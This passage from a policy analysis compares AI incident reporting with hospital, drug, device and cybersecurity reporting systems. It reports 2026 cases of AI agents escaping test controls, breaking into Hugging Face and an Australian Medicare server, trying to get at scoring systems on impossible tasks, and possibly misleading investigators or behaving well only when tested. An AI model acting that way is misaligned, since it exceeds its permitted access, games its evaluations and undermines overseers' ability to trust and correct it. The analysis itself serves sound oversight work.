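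California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they take certain concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief senior management every quarter.

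An ASRS for AI engineers could add to this. Like pilots, engineers are numerous enough to have some anonymity, at least within a large company, and they could describe a near miss to an outside body without having to decide whether anyone had broken the law. But an engineer's report is more likely than a pilot's to contain trade secrets, and colleagues on a small team might quickly guess who wrote it. The outside body would need staff who could handle commercially sensitive material and who understood the systems well enough to remove identifying details while keeping the lesson.

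The protection in SB 53 is also narrow. It covers employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's requirements, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. An engineer who saw OpenAI's agents reach the open internet in late May would have known that a control had failed. To be sure of protection under this provision, the engineer would also have had to judge whether the failure posed a catastrophic risk under the law's demanding definition.

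## What medicine shows about turning reports into corrections

Persuading people to report a failure does not ensure that anybody fixes its cause. Hospitals borrowed incident reporting from aviation and have collected millions of reports over more than 20 years. Yet staff still do not report most harm to patients, and hospitals often change nothing in response to the reports they receive.

### How much harm the reports miss

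Researchers can measure what hospital staff leave out of their reports by comparing the reports with patients' charts. Classen, Resar and colleagues did this in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (2011) for 795 randomly chosen adults who had stayed at three large American hospitals in October 2004. Reviewers searched each chart for *triggers*, which are entries that often accompany harm, such as an abnormal lab result or a dose of an antidote. When they found one, they read further to see whether medical care had injured the patient, and a doctor had to confirm the finding. The researchers also ran an automated search of the codes that hospitals record when a patient leaves.

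| Method | Harms found, out of 393 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chart review using triggers | 354 | 90% |
| Automated search of discharge codes | 35 | 9% |
| Staff reports | 4 | 1% |

All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so neglect is unlikely to explain the result. But the 1% probably understates how well staff report *mistakes*. Classen and colleagues counted any physical injury from care that needed further treatment or monitoring, preventable or not, and a nurse who sees a known side effect of a necessary drug may not think of it as an incident. AHRQ PSNet (2014), a US government digest of patient safety research, summarises a similar finding from a large Texas health system, where voluntary reports and discharge codes together would have revealed less than 5% of the harm that arose in hospital.

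The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) did the same exercise nationally. Inspectors drew a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people (Roehr 2012, *US hospital incident reporting systems do not capture most adverse events*). They identified the harm these patients had suffered and asked the hospitals for any matching incident reports. Staff had reported an estimated 14% of the harm, according to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*.

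Hospital administrators said that in 61% of all the cases, staff had not seen the event as something to report. In another 25%, staff usually reported that kind of event but had not done so this time. Administrators may be reluctant to mention fear of punishment, so it may still have played a part. But the figures suggest that much of the underreporting would continue even with a safe harbour, because people cannot report what they do not recognise as an incident. Google's view that Gemini's intrusions were a case of "mistaken identity" looks like the same problem.

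According to Levy (2012), in *Tracking Adverse Events*, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy after only five. If staff report 14% of harmful events and one report in eight leads to a policy change, about two in every hundred harmful events lead to a policy change through reporting. Not every injury calls for a new policy, but a hospital manager who believed the system was catching and fixing most problems would have been badly wrong.

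HHS OIG repeated the work in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025. The share missed had fallen sharply, to half, but this time the inspectors also gave hospitals credit for harm they had found by other means. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that medical record reviews flagged 54% of the 94 events that hospitals captured, and that real-time monitoring flagged 40%. Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which the inspectors had enough information to tell what happened next.

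Compulsory reporting did not solve the problem either. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events to an outside authority. The hospitals already knew about these events, but HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported only five. Fifteen is a small sample, but the result suggests that AI laws may also miss incidents if they rely on companies to decide whether their own incidents meet the legal definition.

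In 2005, Congress tried to encourage sharing by creating patient safety organisations, which collect confidential reports from hospitals and look for lessons. Twenty years later, HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* concluded that the scheme had fallen short nationally. Some hospitals were still reluctant to share data because they were unsure how far the law protected it. Definitions of harm also varied so widely that it was difficult to combine reports and look for trends. An AI safe harbour with vague terms could easily fall short for the same reasons.

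### Three million reports a year in England

England built the largest system of this kind. The National Reporting and Learning System gathered about 30 million records, mostly from hospitals, between October 2003 and June 2024, when the National Health Service (NHS) shut it down. Its successor receives about three million a year, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*. The typical delay between an incident and its arrival in the national database has fallen from 20 days under the old system to less than a day.

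There are too many reports for anyone to read them all. NHS England's *Reviewing patient safety events and developing advice and guidance* says that the national team's clinicians review about 32,000 records a year, between 1% and 2% of those that arrive. They concentrate on deaths, severe harm, certain listed categories and everything that patients send in. A single report can lead the team to search earlier records for similar events, including ones that hurt nobody. The millions of unread reports are therefore still useful, because the team can search them once one case has shown what to look for.

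According to NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Patient safety review and response report* (2019), the team took 48 issues forward for possible national action between October 2018 and March 2019 but issued only four alerts. In one, it told hospitals to adopt a standard way of identifying unconscious or unknown patients. It handled many other issues without an alert. For example, after patients swallowed steroid solutions meant as a mouthwash, it worked with another organisation on the problem.

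An issue has to pass several tests before it becomes an alert. The team asks whether it is new or under-recognised, whether someone else could fix it at source, such as a manufacturer redesigning a device, and whether it is more likely than not to cause at least one avoidable death or disability per 50 million people in the next year. It also asks whether hospitals can do anything more constructive than tell staff to be careful. Few of the warnings that followed the AI breaches of 2026 would have passed that last test. Developers can do more with advice to check whether their tasks are impossible to complete than with a warning that agents may escape.

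NHS England and NHS Improvement estimated that the work of those six months would save 40 lives a year. This is their own estimate, and nobody can count the patients who would otherwise have died. But four alerts would not have to prevent many deaths to justify the cost of a small team.

#### Why the totals say little about safety

NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) reports that staff and others recorded 829,300 events in the first three months of 2026. Of the incidents with a harm grade, 64% did no physical harm. Acute trusts, which run general hospitals, recorded between 9 and 124 incidents for every 1,000 days patients spent in hospital beds. The trust with the highest rate is very unlikely to be 14 times as dangerous as the one with the lowest. NHS England warns that a low rate may mean staff are not reporting incidents, and that a high one may reflect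 a more open culture.

*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) examined 5.9 million reports from English acute hospitals. It found no association between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were, and advised against using reporting rates to judge safety. Hospitals tended to report more when staff said that managers encouraged reporting and told them what had changed as a result, and less when staff said that the hospital punished people involved in incidents. These correlations were all weak, and they don't show whether the conditions staff described came before the reporting rates or after them.

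A government that ranked AI developers by the number of incidents they reported would make the same mistake. After the Hugging Face breach, several companies searched their records and found incidents they had missed, and the companies that searched most thoroughly probably looked the least safe.

#### Macrae's criticism

Carl Macrae, a psychologist who has studied safety in both aviation and healthcare, thinks hospitals copied the wrong part of aviation. Airlines had investigated accidents for decades when they began collecting reports, and investigators used the reports mainly to decide where to look. Healthcare had no such tradition and built databases instead. Hospitals asked staff to report everything, so common and well-understood events such as falls filled the system, and managers took a rising number of reports as a sign of success. Macrae thinks repeated reports of the same problem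 are a sign that staff are willing to speak up but the organisation is not learning.

Macrae would keep reports short because first accounts are often wrong and an investigation will have to establish the facts. The effort saved on forms and classification should go into investigations and repairs led by a safety team that does not answer to the managers whose work it examines.

Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens (2015), in *Opportunities for incident reporting*, replied that their group had learned lessons from more than 50,000 written reports from general practice. They agreed that just asking for more reports would not help, but saw value in seeking them from particular professions or about particular problems. Macrae (2015), in *Author response*, accepted that such analysis can produce insights and help choose what to investigate, but maintained that collecting data still distracts many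 organisations from working together on improvement. Their positions are close. Reading 50,000 reports closely is itself a form of investigation, and most hospitals do not have a university research group to do it.

Later evidence suggests that follow-up varies enormously. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (2025) cites a study in which only 3% of processed reports included written advice on preventing a repeat. *Planned improvement actions based on patient safety incident reports in Estonian hospitals* (Uibu, Põlluste and colleagues, 2023) found improvement actions in 83% of reports, though these plans may not all have been carried out. The two hospitals had a combined total of only 1,973 reports over two years, few enough for somebody to consider each one, which fits Macrae's argument.

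### How drug and device regulators find a signal

A single report about a drug is harder to interpret than one about a fall. If a patient's liver fails two weeks after they start a new medicine, the cause may be the medicine, the illness or another drug. Regulators therefore look for drugs and symptoms that are reported together unusually often. One of the simplest measures of this is the *proportional reporting ratio*, or PRR.

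Suppose that a regulator has these reports (the figures are invented):

| | Liver failure | Any other problem |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 180 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 |

The ratio compares the share of Drug X's reports that mention liver failure with the share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/200) / (1,000/100,000) = 0.10 / 0.01 = 10

Liver failure makes up ten times as large a share of reports about Drug X as of reports about other drugs. Under a common rule of thumb, a drug and a reaction count as a signal if there are at least three reports, this ratio (the PRR) is 2 or more, and a standard statistical test suggests chance is an unlikely explanation. Drug X easily meets all three criteria, so a specialist would now read the 20 reports and look for better evidence.

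The PRR cannot measure how often the drug causes liver failure, because every number in the formula is a count of reports, not patients. Twenty cases would be one in 100 if 2,000 people took Drug X and one in 100,000 if two million did, but the PRR would be 10 in both cases. Doctors also leave many cases unreported, and nobody knows how many.

Changes in reporting can also move the ratio, even when the drug's effects stay the same. If doctors lost interest in reporting headaches and b fell from 180 to 80, the PRR would double to 20. If a scandal over another drug brought in 4,000 extra reports of liver failure, c would rise to 5,000 and the PRR for Drug X would fall to about 2, close to the level at which the regulator would stop noticing the drug.

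#### A vaccine that regulators caught

RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, went on sale in the United States in 1998. Trials had found a few cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it, but too few to establish a link. By July 1999 the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of the condition after about 1.5 million doses.

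Chance alone could have produced about that many cases in the week after vaccination. But officials knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number was probably higher. They recommended suspending the vaccine that month while they investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants confirmed the danger and put the risk at about one in 10,000 infants. Simply dividing 15 reports by 1.5 million doses would have given a rate of one in 100,000 doses, which might have seemed reassuring.

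The system worked because officials knew what to look for and acted before they were certain. They then did a proper study instead of treating the reports as conclusive.

#### Surgical staplers

Surgical staplers close wounds and seal blood vessels inside the body, and a misfire can be fatal. In the United States, manufacturers must report device malfunctions and injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and surgeons and researchers can search most of those reports in a public database. But for about 20 years, the FDA let makers of certain devices report well-known problems in periodic summaries, which it did not put in the database. The summaries were meant to save everyone from processing thousands of near-identical reports.

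In March 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that the public database had received fewer than 100 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while manufacturers had sent the FDA nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the other channel, which was not public. A surgeon who checked the public record would have concluded that misfires were rare. The FDA then told hospitals that it had received more than 41,000 reports about surgical staplers and staples since 2011, including 366 deaths. It ended the programme within months, released the old records, and in 2021 put staplers used inside the body under stricter rules.

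This could happen even if no manufacturer concealed anything, because the FDA had the reports and the people using the staplers did not. Quarterly summaries are the sensible way to collect reports of AI near misses, but they carry the same risk, and California plans to publish only combined, anonymised figures once a year. Other developers would need to know at least how many near misses of each type occurred and how they happened, soon enough to check their own systems.

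#### Could the ratio work for AI?

Comparing companies by PRR would be a bad idea because there are so few frontier developers that one company's reporting habits could skew the comparison group, as the scandal over another drug did in the example. Comparing kinds of task is more promising. If attacks on an automated scorer appeared in 30 of 60 reports from cybersecurity tests but in only 10 of 200 reports from other work, the PRR would be 10. That would be a good reason to examine how developers score cybersecurity tests, regardless of which company had sent in the most reports.

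AI developers also know how many tasks their agents attempted, while drug regulators usually lack a comparable record of exposure. A company that found 500 control incidents in ten million runs could report a rate of one in 20,000. That rate would still include only detected incidents, so a company with poor monitoring would look safe.

### England's safety investigator

Most reports cannot explain why something went wrong. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates selected safety problems to find their causes across the health system. It does not assign blame, determine legal liability or decide whether a regulator should discipline anyone.

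HSSIB can compel health workers to cooperate, but in return the law restricts what it can do with their evidence. MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body* describes this arrangement as essential if doctors are to take part without fear. HSSIB's *How we investigate* explains that knowingly or recklessly disclosing protected material is an offence, and that courts cannot usually admit HSSIB's reports as evidence.

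HSSIB may still disclose protected material to deal with a safety risk or help prosecute an offence, and the High Court can order it to do so. According to HSSIB's *Sharing information*, other investigators can also use their own powers to interview the same people and obtain the same patient notes. The protection therefore covers what a nurse tells HSSIB but not the facts of the case. This comes close to the use protection that would suit AI developers, and it partly answers the objection that confidentiality shelters negligence.

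Bereaved families may reasonably find the bargain frustrating, and so may coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths. A family may want to know exactly what a doctor told investigators, but HSSIB can publish such material only if it judges that the benefit to patients outweighs the risk of deterring future witnesses. The government at first intended to let coroners see protected material, but the MDU, which defends doctors in legal disputes, campaigned against this.

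#### Moving the investigator into the regulator

A 2026 bill would abolish HSSIB and give its work to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and can take action against them. The government's fact sheet, *Health Bill*, argues that investigators and regulators could learn from each other and that the CQC would keep the ban on disclosure. But the CQC warned that its investigators would hold information that its regulators did not know about and could not use, and that the two arms might face each other in court, according to Healthcare Management's article *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*.

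HSSIB's head, Rosie Benneyworth, told MPs that the law "needs to be much clearer" about protecting the material, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*. A nurse deciding whether to speak frankly is unlikely to study the rules that separate two departments of the same organisation. Pilots distrusted the FAA in 1975 for much the same reason.

### What press-based databases can show

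AI has no record equivalent to a patient's chart that outsiders can read. The best-known public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, rely heavily on journalism. Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, whose editors group the published accounts of each one.

Both are good for finding precedents. A hospital planning to buy a diagnostic system or a police force considering facial recognition can look up how similar systems have failed. Both also cover deepfake scams, wrongful arrests and other harms from AI that the frontier laws leave out, and neither depends on companies being willing to report their own failures.

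Because they depend on published accounts, they cannot give early warning of a failure that a company has not disclosed, and they will hardly ever include near misses inside a laboratory. Reporters also usually cannot explain the technical cause of a failure, because they have not seen the logs.

Totals from these databases have the same weakness as hospital reporting rates. A rise in entries might mean that AI is failing more often, that more people are using it, or that editors are more interested in the subject. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will get more coverage than an agent that quietly deletes a small firm's invoices.

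They are useful for checking official systems, much as chart review is used to check hospital reports. A government could list the incidents that became public in a year, pick out those that met the legal definition, and count how many its own office had heard about before they became public. The result would probably overstate the share of all incidents that the office hears about, because companies have more reason to report events that journalists are likely to find. California's legal definition is so narrow that few, if any, of the 2026 breakouts would have been counted.

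### What METR could and could not examine

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was more like an HSSIB investigation than a database entry, and it showed in six days that outside investigation of an AI incident is practical. But OpenAI set the inquiry's limits, which excluded several of the questions that matter most for an alert system.

| Question | Could METR's inquiry answer it? |
|---|---|
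| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | Largely: this was its main subject |
| How did agents first reach the internet in May? | No: the period under study began on 26 June |
| Why did OpenAI restart its tests on 7 July? | Not fully: the inquiry concentrated on the agents, not the company's decisions |
| When did OpenAI realise that its agents were responsible? | No: the period ended on 13 July, a week before the date OpenAI gives |
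| Did the later repairs work? | No |
| Were other developers' agents attempting impossible tasks too? | No: it covered one company |

METR could not compel anyone to speak and had no legal power to protect an employee who contradicted the company. An engineer who thought managers had ignored a warning would have had good reason to keep quiet. Readers also have to take METR's word that OpenAI's redactions removed little.

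None of this makes the inquiry a poor one, and METR was open about its limits. But a statutory investigator could have asked the remaining questions and, if the law gave it access to the documents, checked the answers.

### Investigations, logs and checked repairs

If governments require independent investigations, as GovAI recommends, the English figures are a reason to keep the number small. Even a well-staffed national team took forward fewer than 100 issues a year from two million reports, and most AI incidents will also need only a short notice and a repair. An investigator could reserve full inquiries for failures that affect outsiders, reveal a new kind of behaviour or recur after a company has promised to fix them. OpenAI's troubles would have qualified under the last criterion on 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, if anyone outside the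 company had known about them.

#### Preserving the evidence

An investigator can do little if the records are lost. Reconstructing a breach would require at least the agent's task, scoring rules, model version, tools, credentials, messages, actions and network traffic. It would also require the staff's own alerts and decisions, which METR's inquiry mostly left out.

Matias and Zhang warn that models may mislead investigators. An agent's explanations and written reasoning are still useful, but they need to be checked against evidence the agent did not write. Network records that the agent cannot alter are much better evidence of which systems it connected to.

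Developers also need to keep records long enough to investigate incidents that they discover late. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took more than two months to notice Claude's false murder tip. A company that deleted everything after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence of both before anyone looked for it. Storing complete records of billions of runs for years would be expensive, so a reasonable rule might require developers to keep compact records of every run's actions and network connections for perhaps a year, and complete records of any run that a monitor or a complaint had flagged.

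These logs would also let auditors do for AI what Classen and colleagues did for hospitals. Auditors could search a sample for triggers, such as a connection to an unexpected address or the use of a password that the task did not require, and then examine those runs closely. If they confirmed 40 reportable incidents and the company had reported 10 of them, the company's capture rate would be 25%. A regulator would learn far more from that figure than from the total number of reports. The search would miss incidents that left no trigger, so auditors should also read some runs without triggers.

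#### Making sure the repair works

NHS trusts must register on a central system when they have completed the actions in a safety alert. Registration shows only that a trust believes it has done the work. Every month, NHS England and NHS Improvement published the names of trusts that missed the deadline, and CQC inspectors look at compliance. Even so, AvMA's *Patient safety alerts* says the charity's research has found that trusts do not always comply in time. *Mind the implementation gap* (2022) similarly says that the recommendations of HSSIB's predecessor need transparent monitoring if they are to lead to action.

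GovAI's last recommendation, that developers make repair plans and that someone check them, could be easier to carry out in AI than in medicine. A developer can test a repair by running the same model on the same task again in a sealed copy of the original environment, while a hospital cannot recreate a patient's death to see whether a new procedure would prevent it.

The choice of test matters. OpenAI's repairs in early July would have passed a test of the route they closed, but agents soon found another route. A better test would have given agents an impossible task and checked whether they tried to get at the scoring system by any means.

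Someone outside the company should choose some of the tests, because a developer that knows them all in advance may fix only what they cover. A model can also learn to behave well for testers, as Matias and Zhang fear, so even if it passes, the investigator should check the logs again a few months later for the same behaviour in ordinary work before closing the case.

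## What cybersecurity shows about fast warnings

Investigations take weeks or months, and an organisation whose server is open to attack cannot wait that long. Cybersecurity teams have long warned people within days, often on incomplete information. OpenAI and Services Australia fell back on a cybersecurity channel in September, when news that an AI agent had broken into a government server arrived in an inbox for reports of software flaws.

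### How a warning about a software flaw travels

On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team wrote privately to the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a vast number of other programs. Anyone who could get a vulnerable server to log a certain line of text could take it over. Chen told Apache first because a public warning would have reached attackers before anybody had a fix. People who find flaws usually keep quiet only for a limited time, so that the software's maker cannot put off fixing the problem indefinitely. Google's Project Zero normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw.

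Details of the Log4j flaw got out on 9 December, and Apache had released a fix by the next day. The flaw also had a number, CVE-2021-44228, in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which the non-profit MITRE runs with US government money. Because each flaw has a single number, a supplier's update, a scanning tool and a government alert can all refer to the same flaw even if they describe it differently.

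CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, put Log4j on its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 10 December and gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with it. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and defenders can take a clear action, usually installing an update. Researchers and companies publish tens of thousands of flaws a year, but CISA listed only about 1,500 in the list's first four years. A busy hospital can therefore start with the list and leave most other flaws for later.

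#### Who may pass a warning on

Security teams mark each sensitive warning with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to tell recipients how widely they may share it. The table uses invented examples to show how OpenAI and the Australian government could have divided up what they knew about the Medicare breach.

| Marking | Who may see it | What might have carried it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Named recipients only | A briefing for a few officials on other portals that might still be open |
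| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation | The exact steps the agent used, for Services Australia's staff |
| TLP:AMBER | The organisation and those of its clients who need to know | Signs of intrusion to look for in server logs |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider professional community | A note to AI developers that an agent blocked at one health site had attacked another |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The prime minister's announcement |

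The GREEN example reflects what happened. According to Information Age, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to the Medicare portal. Other developers could have used that fact in August without learning anything that would help a human attacker break in.

The markings have no legal force. They work because a company that ignores them will stop receiving warnings.

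#### Sharing centres, and the one proposed for AI

Companies also warn one another through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, which American industries began to set up after a presidential directive in 1998. A bank that notices a new kind of attack can send the details to the financial industry's ISAC, whose staff can warn other members without naming the bank.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre of this kind for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, but gave no opening date. The closest thing the government has announced since then appears to be a group that will bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). A power company might learn about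 a flaw in its software from the group, but it is less clear that an AI developer would learn why another developer's agents had escaped.

CISA would be an obvious agency to connect the two industries, since it already warns infrastructure operators about attacks. But it is not on the White House's AI task force, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with those operators as a result. A report described in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) instead proposes making AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency.

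Sharing also depends on legal protection. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that infrastructure associations have asked Congress for a ten-year renewal of the 2015 law.

### Reporting in stages

European cyber law deals with the conflict between speed and accuracy by requiring several reports instead of one. The NIS2 directive covers operators of services such as energy, transport, health care and cloud computing. An operator that becomes aware of a significant incident has three deadlines:

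1. Within 24 hours, it sends an early warning, which says whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends a notification with a first assessment of the severity and impact, plus any technical signs that would help others recognise the same intrusion.
3. Within a month of that notification, it sends a final report on what happened, the likely cause and the remedies.

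The operator does not need to know the cause to meet the first deadline, and it can correct the early warning in the second message. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the operator sends a progress report then and the final report later. Under NIS2, notifying does not in itself increase an operator's liability.

The directive also sets a deadline for the government. The authority or response team that receives an early warning should reply within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the operator asks, advice on what to do.

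The Cyber Resilience Act applies a similar timetable to the makers of software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report severe security incidents affecting their products and any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. Before the Act passed, dozens of security experts objected that governments would receive details of unfixed flaws, which spies or thieves might then obtain. The final text only partly answers this objection by letting national response teams delay passing a report on when there are good security reasons.

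| Law | Who reports | First report | Later reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Operators of important services in the EU | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report a month after that | In force, through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix (flaws) or a month after the 72-hour notice (incidents) | Reporting duties apply since 11 September 2026 |
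| US cyber incident reporting law of 2022 | Operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Updates when important new facts emerge | Final rule at the White House |

#### Why the American rule is late

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces it to concerns after attacks such as SolarWinds, in which Russian spies got into government networks through a software update, and Colonial Pipeline, in which a ransomware gang caused the shutdown of a major fuel pipeline. Before the law, the government relied on companies to report incidents voluntarily.

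More than four years later, the duty has still not taken effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

The law left CISA to decide which organisations and incidents it would cover. CISA's proposal of April 2024 would have applied to an estimated 316,000 organisations. Commenters complained that it covered too many companies, would flood the agency with low-impact reports, demanded sensitive information from victims and did little to align with other reporting rules, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*.

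CISA then missed both the statutory deadline of October 2025 and its own target of May 2026, which Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) had reported in August 2025. The agency planned more public meetings for March and April 2026 but had to cancel them when the Department of Homeland Security's funding lapsed, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) explains. It held them in June and set a new target of September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

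The funding lapse cannot be the main cause of the delay, because CISA had already postponed the rule to May before the lapse. The harder problem was setting a threshold after the law had passed, when hundreds of thousands of organisations wanted to influence it. California avoided this by defining a critical safety incident in SB 53 itself. Its reporting duty took effect within months, but the definition was so narrow that it has apparently covered none of the 2026 breakouts. An AI law could combine the two approaches by requiring a simple first notice in the statute and letting an agency decide what later reports must contain.

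### The Medicare breach on a staged clock

NIS2's deadlines are a useful test of what staged reporting could have achieved in OpenAI's breach of an Australian portal, though they would not have applied to it. The deadlines run from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so that is the latest reasonable starting date.

| Stage | Due | What OpenAI could probably have said | What had happened by then |
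|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 13 August | An agent got into the Medicare statistics server in June; we are still checking what it did | OpenAI had sent nothing |
| Notification | 15 August | How the agent got in, what it read, and whether there was any sign of patient data | OpenAI had sent nothing |
| Final report | 15 September | The agent's task, why the controls failed and what OpenAI had changed | OpenAI had sent its first email five days earlier |

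The second row may be optimistic, since OpenAI had been searching billions of runs and might have needed longer than three days to study this one. The email it eventually sent, reported by Information Age, gives an idea of the facts involved. OpenAI wrote that the model had run instructions on the server without a password by sending them through the public reporting interface. The model had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or kept a way back in.

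If OpenAI had emailed on 13 August instead of 10 September, and Services Australia had taken just as long to respond, staff would have confirmed the weakness on 18 August instead of 15 September. Both email dates were Thursdays, so the weekend would have caused the same delay. The portal would have stayed open for 60 days after the breach instead of 88.

A 24-hour deadline would therefore have removed 28 days of exposure, a little under a third of the total. It could not have shortened the first 54 days, before OpenAI is known to have found the breach. There is no public sign that an attacker used the hole during those 28 days, so the deadline might have had no practical benefit, though neither OpenAI nor Services Australia could have known that in August.

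The Australian side could have saved a few more days. OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours because the team checked that inbox once a day. A duty to reply within 24 hours, like the one in NIS2, would have required somebody to look sooner. Services Australia already had a round-the-clock security operations centre, whose analysts validated the report overnight once it reached them.

#### What OpenAI and Australia have changed

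OpenAI had come close to staged reporting over the Hugging Face breach. It told Hugging Face on the day it found the link, told the public a day later, and published its technical report three days after NIS2's timetable would have required a final report. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report described several missed warning signs and disclosed that the agents had also got into other outside systems. OpenAI was evidently able to tell a victim quickly. One difference from the Australian case is that Hugging Face had already announced its breach, while the Australians knew nothing about theirs.

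Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learnt that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He promised immediate notice of future breaches, with regular updates, and said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner".

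The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also faults the government's procedures, which were designed and tested for malicious cyber activity and did not identify the incident as a new kind of event. Officials were unsure how novel it was, so they did not consider the wider implications early on.

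PM&C recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting on AI safety, covering misaligned behaviour as well as break-ins by agents. *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the government backed all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, but this does not commit it to a reporting deadline, because the recommendation is only to consider one.

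### Does a faster warning reduce harm?

The best evidence comes from a 2014 experiment on Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from the memory of web servers. About three weeks after the flaw became public, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues found about 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable. They emailed the operators of a randomly chosen half first. By the time they emailed the rest, about 40% of the first group had fixed the flaw, compared with 27% of the second.

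Because the emails went to randomly chosen operators, the warning very probably caused the difference. That is impressive for a message from strangers about a flaw that had been in the news for weeks. But most of the warned operators still had not acted, and the researchers measured only repairs, so nobody knows how many break-ins the emails prevented.

Other evidence is weaker. In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 warnings to organisations whose internet-facing devices had flaws that ransomware gangs were known to use, and owners later fixed, shielded or took offline about half of the devices. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have done this anyway. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (2026) reports that Australia's cyber agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80%. That figure measures the agency's effort and perhaps the growing danger,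 but not whether the warnings made anyone safer.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that examined major cyber incidents, found in 2022 that attackers had exploited the Log4j flaw less than many experts had predicted. The quick and very public response may have helped. It also took a lot of staff time, and one federal department told the board that it had spent 33,000 hours on the problem.

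#### Early reports are often wrong

In November 2011, an Illinois intelligence centre wrongly reported that hackers in Russia had burned out a pump at a water utility near Springfield. The report leaked, and newspapers described the incident as possibly the first destructive cyberattack on an American utility. Federal investigators found no sign of an intrusion. A contractor had logged in from Russia while on holiday there five months earlier. His username was in the log, but nobody had phoned him before sending the report.

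This is a good reason to make a phone call, but not to wait a month. Most of the damage came from the leak and the report's confident tone. A confidential message saying that someone had logged in from Russia and that the cause was unknown would have been true. Similarly, the first notice of an AI incident should include only what the developer has seen, such as which system its agent reached and when, and leave the cause blank.

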